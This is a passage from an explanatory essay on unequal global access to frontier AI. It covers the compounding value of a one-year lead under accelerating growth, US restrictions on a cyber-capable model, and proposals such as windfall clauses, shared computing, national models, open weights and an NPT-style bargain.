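Some researchers think poorer countries have more choice than this suggests. A report by the software company SAS and the Global Center on AI Governance, summarised in The Media Online's *Why Africa's AI moment is a strategic lever* (2026), argues that countries with young populations and few old AI systems can design good rules from the start. It also warns that Africa could end up only consuming imported AI. Selamawit Engida Abdella, who co-wrote the report, says a country can be sovereign without isolating itself, as long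 as it has meaningful control over the data and models that shape its economy. SAS sells AI software, so it has an interest in this optimism. Countries with few existing AI systems may also have few people who know how to inspect the ones they adopt.

The Indian corporate adviser Sridharan argues in *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, published in The Indian Express, that a formally sovereign country may be unable to act independently if its critical digital infrastructure is abroad, because others can use that dependence as leverage.

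### What a one-year lead is worth

Eighteen days without Fable 5 did little lasting damage. A similar delay could matter much more if AI greatly accelerated research and production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a small lead becomes proportionally larger if growth keeps speeding up, even if everyone is on the same growth path.

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and one is a year ahead. If both economies grow by 3 per cent a year, the leader's output is always 1.03 times the follower's, so the proportional gap between them stays the same.

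Now suppose that the follower's output at time *t* is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is a date in the future. The leader reaches each level a year earlier, so its output is 1/(*T* − *t* − 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio between them:

(*T* − *t*) / (*T* − *t* − 1)

| Years before *T* | Follower's output | Leader's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
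| 1.25 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 5 |

Neither country has slowed down. The follower is still one year behind, but the leader now does so much in a year that the same delay leaves a much larger gap in output. For a lead of any length, the leader's output is double the follower's when the time left before *T* is twice the lead. A country with an 18-day lead would therefore have double the follower's output 36 days before *T*.

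This growth path is an assumption, not a forecast. The formula ends in infinite output, which is impossible, so real growth would have to slow at some point. It might slow long before the ratio reached 2, since factories and power stations take time to build, and the follower could also limit the gap by copying or buying the leader's discoveries. The size of the gap depends almost entirely on the curve chosen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the widening gap with a different curve, on which the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at one point and about 150 times as large one unit of time later.

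A leading country might also make its advantage permanent, for example by buying up rare minerals or filing patents on an enormous scale. A promise to share AI later is therefore worth less if growth is accelerating.

### Security and dependence

The case for limiting access is strongest for models like Mythos, because early access gives defenders a head start on attackers. They need it because, according to Anthropic, checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. In June, Anthropic did not yet have safeguards strong and precise enough to block attacks without also blocking defence, and it knew of no other developer that did.

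BetaKit reported that some critics see the restriction as a marketing ploy to make customers think the technology is indispensable. The 10,000 flaws suggest the danger was real, though that number comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic also gives the best reason not to restrict access for long. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the strongest defensive tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 participants, at most about one in a thousand of the organisations that would need those tools.

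The security case for excluding people by nationality is weaker. Lutnick's order treated a Belgian water company the same as a Chinese spy. That might be defensible as a hurried first step while officials worked out whom they could trust, but Anthropic had already selected foreign organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and the exemption of 26 June still favoured American ones.

Exclusion also gives countries a reason to build rival systems. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made its civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. The European Union built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, partly to avoid depending on the American military, and began offering services in 2016. Similarly, the Atlantic Council recounts how American companies in the 1990s sold security products with weakened encryption abroad until open-source alternatives, European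 pressure and commercial demand made US export controls unworkable. The EU secured better terms for its members first, and African countries benefited only incidentally.

TechCentral warns that cutting off the Global South from American AI could drive it towards China. A country that adopts Chinese models has less reason to follow American safety rules, and the United States can no longer threaten to cut it off. Supporters of controls can reply that rivals need time to build alternatives. Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, took well over a decade, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. A delay of several years may be what the United States wants if it expects AGI soon, but it would still have to decide what to offer other countries in the meantime.

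### Ways to widen access

The main proposals share different things.

| Remedy | What it shares | Main cost | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall commitment | Income | Part of a developer's extreme profits | The developer and its shareholders |
| Shared computing | Use | Chips, electricity and staff | Funders, the host country and governments that control chip exports |
| National models | Use, and control of that model | Training and constant updates | The country itself, if it can get chips |
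| Open weights | Use | Nobody can recall the model; users pay to run it | The developer, unless a government forbids publication |
| Access in return for safety rules | Use, and possibly a voice | Members accept limits; suppliers lose some power to cut them off | Supplier governments, developers and recipients |

A windfall commitment costs a company almost nothing today because it applies only to profits far beyond anything a company has yet earned. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed one in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), with an illustrative scale based on a company's profits as a share of world output. The company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company earns $2 trillion in a year:

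- on the first $100 billion it pays nothing
- on the next $900 billion it pays 1 per cent, or $9 billion
- on the last $1 trillion it pays 20 per cent, or $200 billion.

The total is $209 billion, or about $26 for each of the world's 8 billion people. If all of it went to the poorest billion, they would get $209 each, a large sum for many of them. But the clause would pay nothing if AI made the world much richer without making any one developer this profitable, which could happen if competition passed the gains to customers or chip makers.

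A company can also revise its commitments. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the company. That stake is worth more than the old promise if OpenAI is very successful, but less in the case of extreme success for which the cap was designed.

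Shared computing helps sooner. India's government subsidises more than 38,000 AI chips that researchers and start-ups can rent for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments endorsed a plan for a $60 billion African AI fund. Raising the money will be much harder than endorsing the plan, and the fund couldn't buy chips that the American government refused to license. Three months before the Kigali plan, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States.

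A country that trains its own model doesn't have to worry about someone else withdrawing it. Swiss public institutions released one called Apertus in September 2025, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. It was far less capable than the best American models, but it could give a ministry a basic service that no foreign order could interrupt. Many poorer countries could not afford to train even a model like this alone, though neighbours with a common language might share the cost.

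Open weights would save countries the cost of training their own models, but the earlier objections about misuse apply, and the releases may not continue. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder's article that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing their models. If the releases stopped, a government could use a model it downloaded in 2026 indefinitely, but it would fall further behind each year.

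The last proposal resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries able to help them develop it agreed to do so. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) applies this idea to AI, proposing that leading countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep it from countries that might misuse it. Sharing the benefits would give recipients a reason to accept safety rules, which a ban alone would not.

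India's experience shows why both sides might hesitate. It refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country that received a powerful model might likewise use it for something the supplier did not intend.

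Recipients need to know that a supplier won't withdraw access over an unrelated dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI equivalent could be a data centre in a neutral country that runs approved models for members and blocks dangerous requests. The data centre would need copies of the developer's weights, so the United States would have to give up the power it used on 12 June, at least over those copies. A jointly owned project modelled on Intelsat would require it to give up that power on a larger scale.

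A smaller reform would give other countries some say without requiring the United States to share model weights or money. The United States could publish its grounds for cutting off access to a model, warn foreign users when there is time, and let them appeal. In an emergency, it could act first and hear the appeal within days. ENISA could then have argued that it was a defender and not a threat, and the Congolese or South African government could have made the same argument without owning a data centre.
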